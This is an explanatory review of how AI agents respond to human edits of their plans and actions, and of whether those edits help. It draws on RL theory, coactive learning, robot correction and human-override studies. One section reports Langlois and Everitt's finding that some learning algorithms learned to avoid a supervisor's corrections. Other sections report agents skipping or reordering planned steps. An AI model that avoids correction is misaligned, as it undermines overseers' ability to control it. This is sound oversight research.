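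The researchers scored each run on three measures. Coverage is the share of the planned steps that the agent carried out at least once. Order is the share that first appeared in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. The overall score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

This score would miss some of the worst consequences of an edit. If the shop's agent deleted the orders before checking the archive, it would score 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.91 overall. If it did everything in order but repeated its original export after the path edit, it would score 1 overall, because repeated steps don't lower the score.

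Agents solved fewer problems without the standard plan, and repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the context. An edit notice could lose influence in the same way, since it appears once, beside one result. If so, repeating the current plan every few steps, including the reviewer's change, might work better than a single notice.

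An incomplete plan could do more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug when they had no plan. When their plan omitted this step, they did so less consistently and solved fewer problems. A reviewer who deletes a step may therefore discourage the agent from doing something useful that it would have done unprompted. If the reviewer removed the archive check to save time, for example, the agent might be less likely to check the file than if it had never had a plan. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret because the model produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs without the reproduction step.

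Models also overrode the plan's order. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first. Writing the test first is sensible when fixing bugs, but a reviewer who tells the shop's agent to email finance before deleting anything needs the agent to keep that order. The models in the study are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may follow instructions more reliably.

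Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested whether agents follow their own plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026). Each agent chose a type of plan, wrote the plan and received it as text while working through the task one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the steps that the program could score in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the range across three models.

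| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

Even for plans about as long as the shop's, agents often skipped or reordered steps. The percentages are uncertain, because agreement between the program and two human judges was only modest on a sample of 100 runs. The judges agreed with each other about as little. A departure from the plan isn't always a mistake, since an agent may learn something during the task that makes a step unnecessary.

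Oota and colleagues also tried having a program, rather than the model, decide which step comes next. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 48% of tasks when it had its plan only as text. A program that made it follow the original steps in a fixed plan raised this to 56%, but one that divided the task into subgoals and assigned each to a worker raised it to 84%.

For a reviewer's edit, however, enforcement has a benefit that these success rates don't measure. If the plan exists only as text, the agent may delete first even though the plan puts the archive check before the deletion. Software that stores the plan and releases one step at a time can withhold the deletion until the check has passed. It can also send the new path to steps 2 and 4, without relying on the model to carry it over from the notice.

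## What training makes of edited actions

An edit can affect an agent after the run ends, because developers may train the model on records of reviewed runs. Edited steps are awkward to train on because the agent proposed one action but a different one ran and produced the result. Training can treat the reviewer's change as part of the agent's environment or as evidence of what the reviewer wants, and the agent can learn different things from the same edit depending on which approach is used.

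### Learning from actions that someone changed

In reinforcement learning, the program observes the state at each step, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy*, *π*, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The standard model of this process, the Markov decision process, assumes that the action the program chooses is the one that runs.

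Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process* adds a rule for what happens between the choice and the action:

*m*(*a* | *π*, *s*) = the probability that *a* runs in state *s* when the learner's policy is *π*

If nothing interferes, *m*(*a* | *π*, *s*) equals *π*(*a* | *s*). A damaged motor or a reviewer who edits actions makes the two differ. The rule *m* can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests the learner in simulation before letting it act.

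In the standard model, several training objectives lead to the same best policy, but Langlois and Everitt show that they lead to different ones once someone modifies actions.

- *Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, whatever happens between choice and result. It takes modifications fully into account.
- *Bellman optimality* gives each action a value, *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* · E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]. Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action *a*′, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rule *m* doesn't appear in the equation, so the learner settles on the policy that would be best if nobody modified anything.
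- *Virtual policy value* replaces the maximum with the average value of the actions that the policy would choose next. It ignores modifications too.
- *Empirical policy value* uses the average value of the actions that actually run next. It accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores them at the current one, and in some environments no policy satisfies it.

Langlois and Everitt prove that matching algorithms converge on these last three solutions, where they exist, if every action runs in every state infinitely often. A reviewer who changes a certain action every time violates this condition, and the learner never observes what that action does.

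### A reviewer who changes A to B

Suppose a job has one state and three possible actions. Action A has a reward of 10, B has a reward of 2 and C has a reward of 5. The reviewer changes A to B nine times in ten and leaves B and C alone.

If the learner proposes A 100 times, A runs about 10 times for a total reward of 100, and B runs about 90 times for a total reward of 180. Proposing A therefore yields 2.8 on average, so a reward maximiser switches to proposing C, which reliably yields 5.

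Instead, a learner that credits each reward to the action that ran values A at 10, because the reward is 10 whenever A runs. It attributes the 90 lower rewards to B, so it keeps proposing A and keeps receiving 2.8.

We can separate the empirical objective from the others by letting the learner first choose between this job and another that always pays 4. We ignore the discount *γ* here.

| Objective | Algorithm | Action it proposes in this job | Job it chooses | Average reward |
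|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | C | This one | 5 |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | A | This one | 2.8 |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | A | This one | 2.8 |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | A | The other one | 4 |

Empirical Sarsa ignores the edit to its current action, so it would still propose A in this job. But at the earlier choice, it correctly predicts that the job will yield only 2.8.

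Langlois and Everitt tested the same four algorithms in three small environments, and the results matched the theory. In one environment, the learner crosses a grid to reach a goal and can drink a bottle of whisky on the way. Drinking earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment often replaces the learner's moves with random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, since neither accounts for the replaced moves. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned not to drink it. In the other two environments, where a supervisor modified the actions, the algorithms that accounted for modifications learned to avoid correction.

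### Which lesson a designer should want

In the example, the better lesson depends on why the reviewer changes A. If the reviewer will be there only during training, the agent should probably keep valuing A at 10, because A will yield 10 once the edits stop. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a self-driving car whose supervisor keeps it on the road during training but won't be there later, so the car's policy shouldn't come to rely on that help.

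If the review is permanent and the reward measures everything that matters, C is the best available proposal. It also saves the reviewer work.

But reviewers often edit an action because it has a drawback that the reward leaves out. An agent that keeps proposing A then needs correcting indefinitely, and one A in ten gets through. If the agent switches to C, the reviewer leaves the action unchanged, but this could be because C is acceptable or because nobody has looked at it closely. Langlois and Everitt see an advantage in learners that ignore modifications. In an environment with a deliberately flawed reward, those learners earned the least reward, but their behaviour made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

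No learner in the table proposes B, even though the reviewer has asked for it nine times in ten. The edit changes which rewards the learner receives, but the learner never treats it as information about which action is better. An agent will learn to propose B only if training also changes the reward.

Langlois and Everitt studied small problems in which a table can hold a value for every state and action. Extending their results to language models is an inference, but developers who train a model on the scores of whole runs face a similar problem in assigning credit to individual actions. Suppose the log shows the agent's original call followed by the edited call's result, as it does under silent substitution. After the cutoff edit, the shop loses 5,000 orders and the run gets a low score. Training then makes the agent's original export less likely, although that export would have saved every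 order. Conversely, if the agent attaches the wrong file and the reviewer fixes it, the run scores well and training rewards attaching the wrong file.

Putting the edited call in the log instead would credit the model with a call it didn't produce. If the log kept both calls and recorded who chose each part, developers could leave the edited step out of this kind of training or learn from the edit separately.

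### Treating an edit as an improvement

*Coactive learning* is a way to learn from the edit itself. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe a system that receives a request *x* and presents a result *y*, such as a list of search results. The user responds with a better result, *ȳ*, but not necessarily the best possible one, *y*\*, which the user may be unable to find. The system never observes the user's utility, *U*, and learns only from the comparison between *y* and *ȳ* in each round.

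The central assumption is that the user's version is an improvement:

*U*(*x*, *ȳ*) − *U*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *α* · [*U*(*x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*x*, *y*)] − *ξ*

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves. If the agent's result is worth 4, the best is worth 10 and the user's version is worth 7, then *α* is 0.5. The slack, *ξ*, measures how far an edit falls short of this standard. The theory allows for bad edits, with a penalty that grows with the slack.

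Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, *w*\* · *φ*(*x*, *y*). Their basic algorithm presents the result that looks best under its current weights, then shifts the weights towards the features of the user's version:

*w* ← *w* + *φ*(*x*, *ȳ*) − *φ*(*x*, *y*)

The average *regret* after *T* rounds is the average gap in utility between the best results and the ones that the system presented. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

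average regret ≤ (1/*αT*) · Σ*ξ* + 2*R*‖*w*\*‖ / (*α*√*T*)

where *R* limits the size of the feature vectors and ‖*w*\*‖ is the size of the true weights. If both are 1, *α* is 0.5 and every edit meets the standard, regret is at most 0.4 after 100 edits and 0.04 after 10,000. No algorithm can beat the 1/√*T* rate in general.

To test the assumption, they used records of 16 students searching with Google and moved the results that each student clicked to the top of the list. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to human assessors' ratings. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements, which roughly describes someone editing one tool call.

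But a local improvement may not improve the whole plan, as the cutoff edit shows. If the system compares *P* with the unrepaired *P*[*a* → *a*′], it will learn to prefer a plan that destroys data. It should compare *P* with the repaired plan, and only after someone has confirmed that the repair is what the reviewer meant.

### Pushing a robot's arm

A person who pushes a robot's arm is also editing its plan. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug too high above a table, and someone pushes the arm down. Traditional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm rises again when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

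Their program first estimates the path that the person wants, *τ*ʜ, by spreading the effect of the push smoothly along the robot's planned path, *τ*ʀ. It then updates its estimate of the person's objective, *θ*:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* · [Φ(*τ*ʜ) − Φ(*τ*ʀ)]

Here Φ adds up features of a path, such as its distance from the table, and *η* sets the size of the update. This update rule is nearly the same as the coactive rule, but Bajcsy and colleagues derive it by modeling the person as approximately rational.

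The robot immediately uses the new objective to replan the rest of its current task. If someone pushes it closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next. The shop needs something similar after the cutoff edit, so that the new meaning of "old" applies to the deletion as well as the export. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reports in detail on a study in which ten people used less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot than a conventional one. They rated the learning robot's understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the conventional robot, but didn't find it more predictable.

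A push can also change things the person meant to leave alone, such as the angle of the mug. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this reduced the average number of time steps that needed a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study of twelve people, it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction and a better final objective when two features were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the robot learned the right height less accurately than when it updated every feature.

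The cutoff edit has the same problem, because an earlier cutoff also means fewer orders and a smaller file. A system that updated every feature at once could conclude that this reviewer likes small files and start splitting unrelated exports. Considering several edits together may help. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that treating each correction as an independent event misses how the corrections are connected. If the shop's reviewer changes the export's date and then makes the same change to the deletion, the two edits are much better evidence of what "old" means than the export edit alone.

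### What else the reviewer could have done

The meaning of an edit also depends on the alternatives. In reward-rational choice, the general account by Jeon and colleagues, the system specifies a set of options, *C*, and a *grounding*, *ψ*, which translates each option into behaviour by the robot or agent. It then assumes that people tend to choose options with a high reward, *r*:

Pr(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*′))), summed over every *c*′ in *C*

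A large *β* means the person nearly always picks the best option, and a *β* of zero means they choose at random. Bayes' rule then turns the choice into evidence about *r*.

Jeon and colleagues distinguish an *improvement*, where *C* contains only the original and the person's version, from a *correction*, where *C* contains every change the person could have made. If we treat the path edit as an improvement, it is evidence only that the `archive/` folder is better than the old location. Treating it as a correction makes it evidence that `archive/` is better than every other folder, which is a lot to infer from one edit.

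The cutoff edit has at least three possible explanations. The reviewer may think "old" means from before 2024, may know that another job has archived the 2024 orders, or may want smaller exports because the tool times out. Each would lead to the same change to step 1, so the edit alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies.

A reviewer who saw the whole plan also chose to leave the other steps alone, and that is evidence too. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

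| Explanation | Probability before the edit | Chance of leaving the other steps alone | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Old" means before 2024 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Another job archived the 2024 orders | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Large exports time out | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |

An editor who thought "old" meant before 2024 would usually have changed the deletion too, and an editor worried about timeouts would usually have added a second export. Leaving the deletion unchanged makes most sense if the 2024 orders are already safe.

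A reviewer who saw only the export could not have changed anything else, so the probabilities should stay at 50%, 25% and 25%. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may misidentify the set of options and draw worse conclusions. A system that wrongly assumed the reviewer had seen the whole plan would infer that the 2024 orders were probably archived elsewhere and, acting on that, could delete the only copies.

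The reviewer's choice of reply type, which Jeon and colleagues call a *meta-choice*, is also evidence. A reviewer who edits a call when they could have rejected it probably accepts the parts they left unchanged. This inference can't be made for the database commands in LangChain's sample configuration, because reviewers can't edit them.

### Learning from edited text

Language models can describe in words what they learn from an edit. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for doing this, and CIPHER, an algorithm for it. After a user edits a draft, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference that best explains the change, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores the description with the context. For a new request, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar contexts, combines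 them and adds the result to the prompt.

The model's weights don't change, and users can read and correct the descriptions. CIPHER needed less editing than the alternatives Gao and colleagues tested, over 200 rounds each of summarising documents and writing emails. GPT-4 simulated the user, with preferences the researchers had written.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, from January 2026, changes the weights instead. An edit from *y* to *y*′ can supply three kinds of training data:

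- a model answer, if training treats *y*′ as the right response;
- a preference, if training treats *y*′ only as better than *y*;
- a cost, if training penalises *y* according to how much the user changed.

The theory assumes that users are more likely to edit towards a better response than away from it, and that each edit has some chance of reaching the best one. Learning from the edits as model answers works well when that chance is high. Learning from them as preferences depends less on it, because the edited response *y*′ only has to be better than the original *y*.

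The experiments used "strong" simulated users, who fixed everything they disliked, and "weak" ones, who fixed only some of it. The table shows how much a strong user then had to edit the trained model's responses, as a proportion of their length. Lower is better, and the proportion can exceed 1.

| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
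|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Model answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training on weak users' edits as model answers barely improved the summaries, as the theory predicts, because a half-finished edit is a poor target. Combining model answers with preferences worked best for summaries, while preferences alone worked best for emails. The researchers didn't test learning from cost, which was hard to implement, and the study had no human participants. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by the standards of late 2026.

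Measuring edits by their length suits prose better than tool calls. A user who rewrites half an email for tone makes a large edit with small consequences. The cutoff edit changes a single digit, so a learner that scores edits by length would treat the original export as almost perfect. CIPHER could make the same mistake, because when an edit is smaller than a set threshold, it infers no new preference and stores the one it just used as correct.

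### Mistakes and exceptions

Some edits make a plan worse, and others suit only the case they were made for. If bad edits keep arriving, the coactive bound does not shrink to zero. For example, if *α* is 0.5 and edits fall short of the standard by 0.1 on average, the bound never drops below 0.2, however many edits the system sees.

More data helps least when the mistakes are all in the same direction. In Losey and colleagues' simulation, the clumsy person tended to pull the robot's arm towards their body. The robot that updated every feature learned to move closer to them, and the person needed extra effort to undo this. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly believes that another job archives last year's orders may make the same bad edit every month, and each repetition will look like more evidence that the edit is right.

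A mistaken lesson can also become hard to detect. Once the agent has learned the 2024 cutoff, it proposes that date without prompting. The reviewer sees their own choice and approves it, so the system records an edit of zero length. CIPHER would then store the preference again, this time supported by an approval.

The danger with one-off edits is that the agent learns from them too quickly. Suppose auditors need the 2024 orders in the live database this month, so the reviewer narrows the job. Suppose also that one reviewer in five has a lasting preference for the earlier date and would make this edit in 90% of runs, while other reviewers would make it in 10%. After one edit, the probability that the reviewer has the lasting preference is 69%. After edits in two separate runs, it is 95% if the edits had independent causes. If the auditors stay for two months and both edits were made for them,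 the second adds almost no evidence.

Some designs limit what an agent learns from an edit. *DoubleAgents* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the system to learn from changes to the format and style of emails but skip changes to content, such as specific dates. The same rule would stop the shop's agent from reusing one month's cutoff in later months, but the agent would also miss a real preference for keeping recent orders. AgentClick, by Zhuang and colleagues, avoids some of the guesswork by saving an edit to memory only when the user gives a reason. People can also find and delete a bad lesson in a written memory, which is much harder once training has spread it through a model's weights.

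A model can learn something dangerous even from a correct edit. If another job really has archived the 2024 orders, the log will show a partial export, a full deletion and a satisfied reviewer. A model trained on that log could learn that a full deletion may follow a partial export. Jeon and colleagues caution that adaptation can do more harm than good when the system's model of the person is wrong, and that designers of safety-critical systems may need to fix some constraints in advance. This is another reason for the shop to put its hard limit on losing orders in the software that runs the deletion, where training on edits can't weaken it.

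## Whether people's edits improve plans

Learning from edits works well only if most edits improve the plan. The same is true of substitution, in which the software runs whatever the reviewer wrote. If people's edits often make plans worse, designers have a stronger reason to check them and let the agent object before anything runs.

How much harm is too much depends on what a bad edit costs. Let *q* be the share of edits that do harm and *L* the average loss from a harmful one. Suppose a check catches a share *r* of the harmful edits and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, and each objection costs the reviewer *c*. If reviewers correct every harmful edit that the system flags and keep the good ones, checking is worthwhile when

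*q* · *r* · *L* > *c* · [*q* · *r* + (1 − *q*) · *f*]

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the loss that the interruptions cause. Say the check catches 80% of harmful edits and flags 20% of good ones, and an objection takes a minute to deal with. If one edit in ten does harm, checking is worthwhile once a harmful edit wastes more than about 3 minutes of work. If one in a hundred does harm, the threshold rises to about 26 minutes. Losing 5,000 orders is far worse than losing 26 minutes of work, so the shop should check any edit that affects the deletion, even if its reviewers are rarely wrong. For less serious mistakes, the shop needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong to decide whether to check.

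### Adjusting a forecast

The largest body of evidence comes from companies where employees adjust an algorithm's output. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand from four supply-chain companies. Software made each forecast, and planners could then change it to account for unusual events such as promotions.

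In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, and planners moved a forecast in the wrong direction more often when they raised it, which suggests they were too optimistic.

An earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives a breakdown for three manufacturers and a retailer. The errors in the table are averages that exclude extreme values.

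| Companies | Direction of adjustment | Software's error | Error after adjustment | Adjustments in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers | Down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer | Up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer | Down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

At the manufacturers, upward adjustments lowered the median error from 20.2% to 17.6% but raised the average error, because a minority of the errors were very large.

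The effect of size probably reflects how much the planners knew, since someone who has heard about a big promotion makes a big change and someone who is unsure makes a small one. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they chose the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Earlier experiments found that people adjust forecasts even when they have no extra information, apparently because they see patterns in random variation.

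Planners also differed in how often they made changes, adjusting 92% of the forecasts at a food manufacturer but only 8% in one of the retailer's product groups.

### Overriding a decision

A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision, so experiments that measure profit are a closer match for an agent's actions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a car parts retailer. Software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in some randomly chosen stores and the merchants in the rest.

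The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that sales records contain little information about a product whose sales have just started to grow, so a merchant's own knowledge is more useful.

A later experiment had the opposite result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied merchants at a spare parts chain who could change the forecast used by an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

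The two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that it's better to correct an algorithm's inputs than its outputs. But it might be, because an algorithm can recalculate everything that depends on a corrected input, whereas an override changes only one result. Similarly, the shop's reviewer can correct an input by telling the agent that "old" means from before 2024, and the agent can then apply the new date to both the export and the deletion. If the reviewer instead changes the date in step 1, that overrides only one output.

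*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software can distinguish good overrides from bad ones in advance. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, algorithms set a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialised in one type of clothing could set a deeper discount, but it had to be the same in every country. The software predicted how each manager's discount would affect the profit margin compared with the algorithms' price.

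Their first experiment covered about 33,000 products whose discounts were in the worse half of these predictions. For 15 days, Zalando blocked a random selection of the discounts without telling the managers. Blocking them cut sales by 65% but raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profits were low to begin with. With the managers' discounts, one half of these products would have lost money overall.

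The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked discounts regardless of the prediction. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly. But blocking the discounts with better predictions reduced profit. Blocking those with worse predictions seemed to raise it, though the increase was not statistically significant.

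These results support objecting to some edits and letting the rest through, but they come from short experiments at one company, which employed three of the four researchers. An agent could do better than Zalando's block by telling the reviewer what looks wrong and letting them explain. Finding a basis for the objection is harder, because Zalando already had software that predicted profit margins and most tool calls have no such prediction. For the shop, the nearest equivalent is a missing precondition, such as *saved*(2024).

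Evidence from pricing also suggests that people add most in unusual cases. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built a model of each salesperson's past pricing at an aluminium retailer and showed the salespeople its recommendations. This raised profit on the affected quotes by 11%. Further analysis suggested that the model's prices would earn more than the salesperson's on most quotes, but that salespeople did better on complex or unusual ones.

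An override that looks like a mistake may also serve an aim left out of the software's objective. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined a supermarket chain whose store managers consistently changed the orders its software recommended. The software was designed to minimise costs, but the managers' incentives could differ. If the shop's reviewer splits an export to avoid slowing the database at a busy time, a system that only counts tool calls would score the edit as a failure.

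### Why people want to edit

People may refuse to use a system they can't correct, which is a reason to allow edits even if they make results slightly worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting them make larger changes made little further difference. Being able to modify the forecasts also led participants to forecast better, but mainly because more of them used the algorithm instead of their own judgment. This doesn't show that their modifications improved the algorithm's forecasts.

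Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, found the same willingness in a pricing game. Participants played competing firms and could use a self-learning algorithm capable of keeping prices high. Between 45% and 86% of them delegated their pricing to it, and they did so more when they could override it. But whether or not they could override it, prices were lower with the algorithm than when participants set them alone, which is good for buyers but isn't what a firm would want from the algorithm.

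An edit button can therefore be worth having because it gets people to use the agent, but its popularity is poor evidence that the edits are good. Similarly, TaskVM's users felt more in control than users of a chat interface but did not make more correct interventions.

### Editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested whether people improve an agent's plans. Its 248 participants were split into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could intervene while the agent carried it out. Each person worked on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or repaying a credit card. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws.

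The table compares the groups that couldn't intervene during execution. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5.

| Task | Plan score without editing | Plan score with editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
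| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing lowered the average plan score across all four groups, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points. It significantly improved the currency plan and significantly worsened the repair plan and the three correct plans. Editing significantly affected results for only two tasks, currency exchange and alarms, in opposite directions.

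Part of the harm comes from the scoring, because a plan that starts at 5 out of 5 can't improve. Reviewers should still leave a correct plan alone, but the overall effect of their edits depends on how many of the agent's plans are correct to begin with. It is more telling that people failed to improve two of the three flawed plans.

The flaw users did sometimes fix was a quirk of the software. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so when its currency plan put two transactions in one step, it left one out. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but most didn't.

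Participants often failed to see that a plan was flawed. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted the plan in each of the three flawed cases, and being able to edit didn't make people's trust significantly more accurate. In an older study of flight planning, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found that seeing a computer's plan first influenced which plan people chose. A reviewer who starts from the agent's proposal may never consider a plan the agent didn't suggest.

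Intervening during execution helped more consistently. In the trip-planning task, the agent had a correct plan but often chose an itinerary that contradicted the user's request. When users could intervene at that point, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. A concrete choice may be easier to judge than a general instruction. Averaged over all six tasks, though, people who could both edit and intervene got 56% of results right, not significantly more than the 54% the agent got alone.

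Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 did so at least once, and they deleted steps more often than they added or split them. Those who could intervene during execution specified an action 445 times but gave the agent feedback before an action only 91 times. In effect, they preferred replacing the agent's action to rejecting it with instructions. However, the tutorial taught participants to use these controls, and they earned a bonus for correct results, so these numbers don't show how often people edit an agent's work in their own jobs.

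The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by late 2026 standards, and users couldn't return to the plan once execution began. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step during planning, so people can see what an edit would do. A reviewer who saw the deletion's date next to the edited export might notice that the two no longer match.

### Noticing what is wrong with a plan

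Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, looked more closely at what people notice. They recruited 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Without using AI, each participant edited an agent's plan for analysing which employees had adopted an AI assistant. The researchers had planted five flaws in the plan. Participants then criticised a finished analysis that had the same five flaws and three others.

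| Planted flaw | People who noticed it in the plan (of 20) | People who noticed it in the finished analysis (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used the assistant | 12 | 5 |
| Measures adoption in only one way | 9 | 8 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 | 2 |
| Shows correlations to stakeholders as a bar chart | 4 | 4 |

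On average, participants noticed about two of the five flaws in the plan. The flaw they noticed most often was that a filter early in the plan removes records that a later step needs, which resembles the problem with the cutoff edit. Still, 8 of the 20 missed it. Fewer people raised it when they saw the finished analysis, which may mean that such flaws are easier to spot in a plan. But everyone edited the plan first, so some may have felt they had already made the point.

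People could find the three extra flaws only by checking a claim against the evidence. Three people noticed that a chart's scale exaggerated tiny differences. Nobody noticed that some of the code didn't do what the text claimed, or that the write-up left out a finding of almost no relationship. Someone reviewing a plan has to make the same kind of comparison to see that step 3 deletes orders that step 1 no longer exports.

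Ma and colleagues counted the flaws that participants caught, but they didn't run the edited plans or measure whether the edits created new problems. In a separate part of the session, participants used an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants who led more of the work themselves understood the result better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of the task (−0.59). Those who had reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their output, although it was no better. With only 20 participants from one company, these correlations are suggestive at best, but they suggest a problem with asking for edits late in a job, because a reviewer who has left most of it to the agent may no longer understand the plan well enough to change it safely.

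### From forecasts to plans

There is much more evidence on forecasting than on agents, but some of it doesn't apply to plans. A forecast edit changes one number, and a small change usually has a small effect, whereas even a small edit to a plan can break later steps, as the cutoff edit does. The forecasting results therefore don't justify having an agent question small edits and accept large ones.

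The likely reason for those results is that people tend to improve an algorithm's output when they have specific information it lacks, such as news of a promotion. An agent could therefore ask what prompted an edit, at least when the edit affects something irreversible, and check the answer where it can.

The average effect of edits also matters less for plans than for forecasts. A company that makes thousands of forecasts can accept some bad adjustments if the good ones outweigh them, but a hundred better file names wouldn't make up for the shop losing its 2024 orders.

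Forecasts are also much easier to evaluate than plans. Once the sales figures arrive, a company can compare them with both the software's forecast and the planner's. Only one version of a plan normally runs, so nobody sees what the other would have done. A simulation can compare the two versions, but only on the conditions someone has written down.

Stronger agents will probably change the balance between helpful and harmful edits, though it isn't obvious in which direction. If more of their plans are correct, more edits will be unnecessary, and people made the correct plans worse in He and colleagues' experiment. But a reviewer's private knowledge will remain valuable however well the agent plans, and the agent's remaining mistakes may be harder to see. The agent in Ma and colleagues' study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo. Of the 15 participants who produced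 a predictive model with it, 11 submitted one with a basic error that made its accuracy look much better than it was, and none of the 11 noticed. A stronger agent may also be better at repairing a plan around a bad edit, or at explaining why it objects to the edit.

The reviewer's skill matters too. An expert who knew the system corrected most of Plover's failed runs, whereas He and colleagues' experiment used crowd workers with a short tutorial. Coding agents also did worse when someone left a useful step out of their plan, so a careless deletion can affect more than the deleted step.

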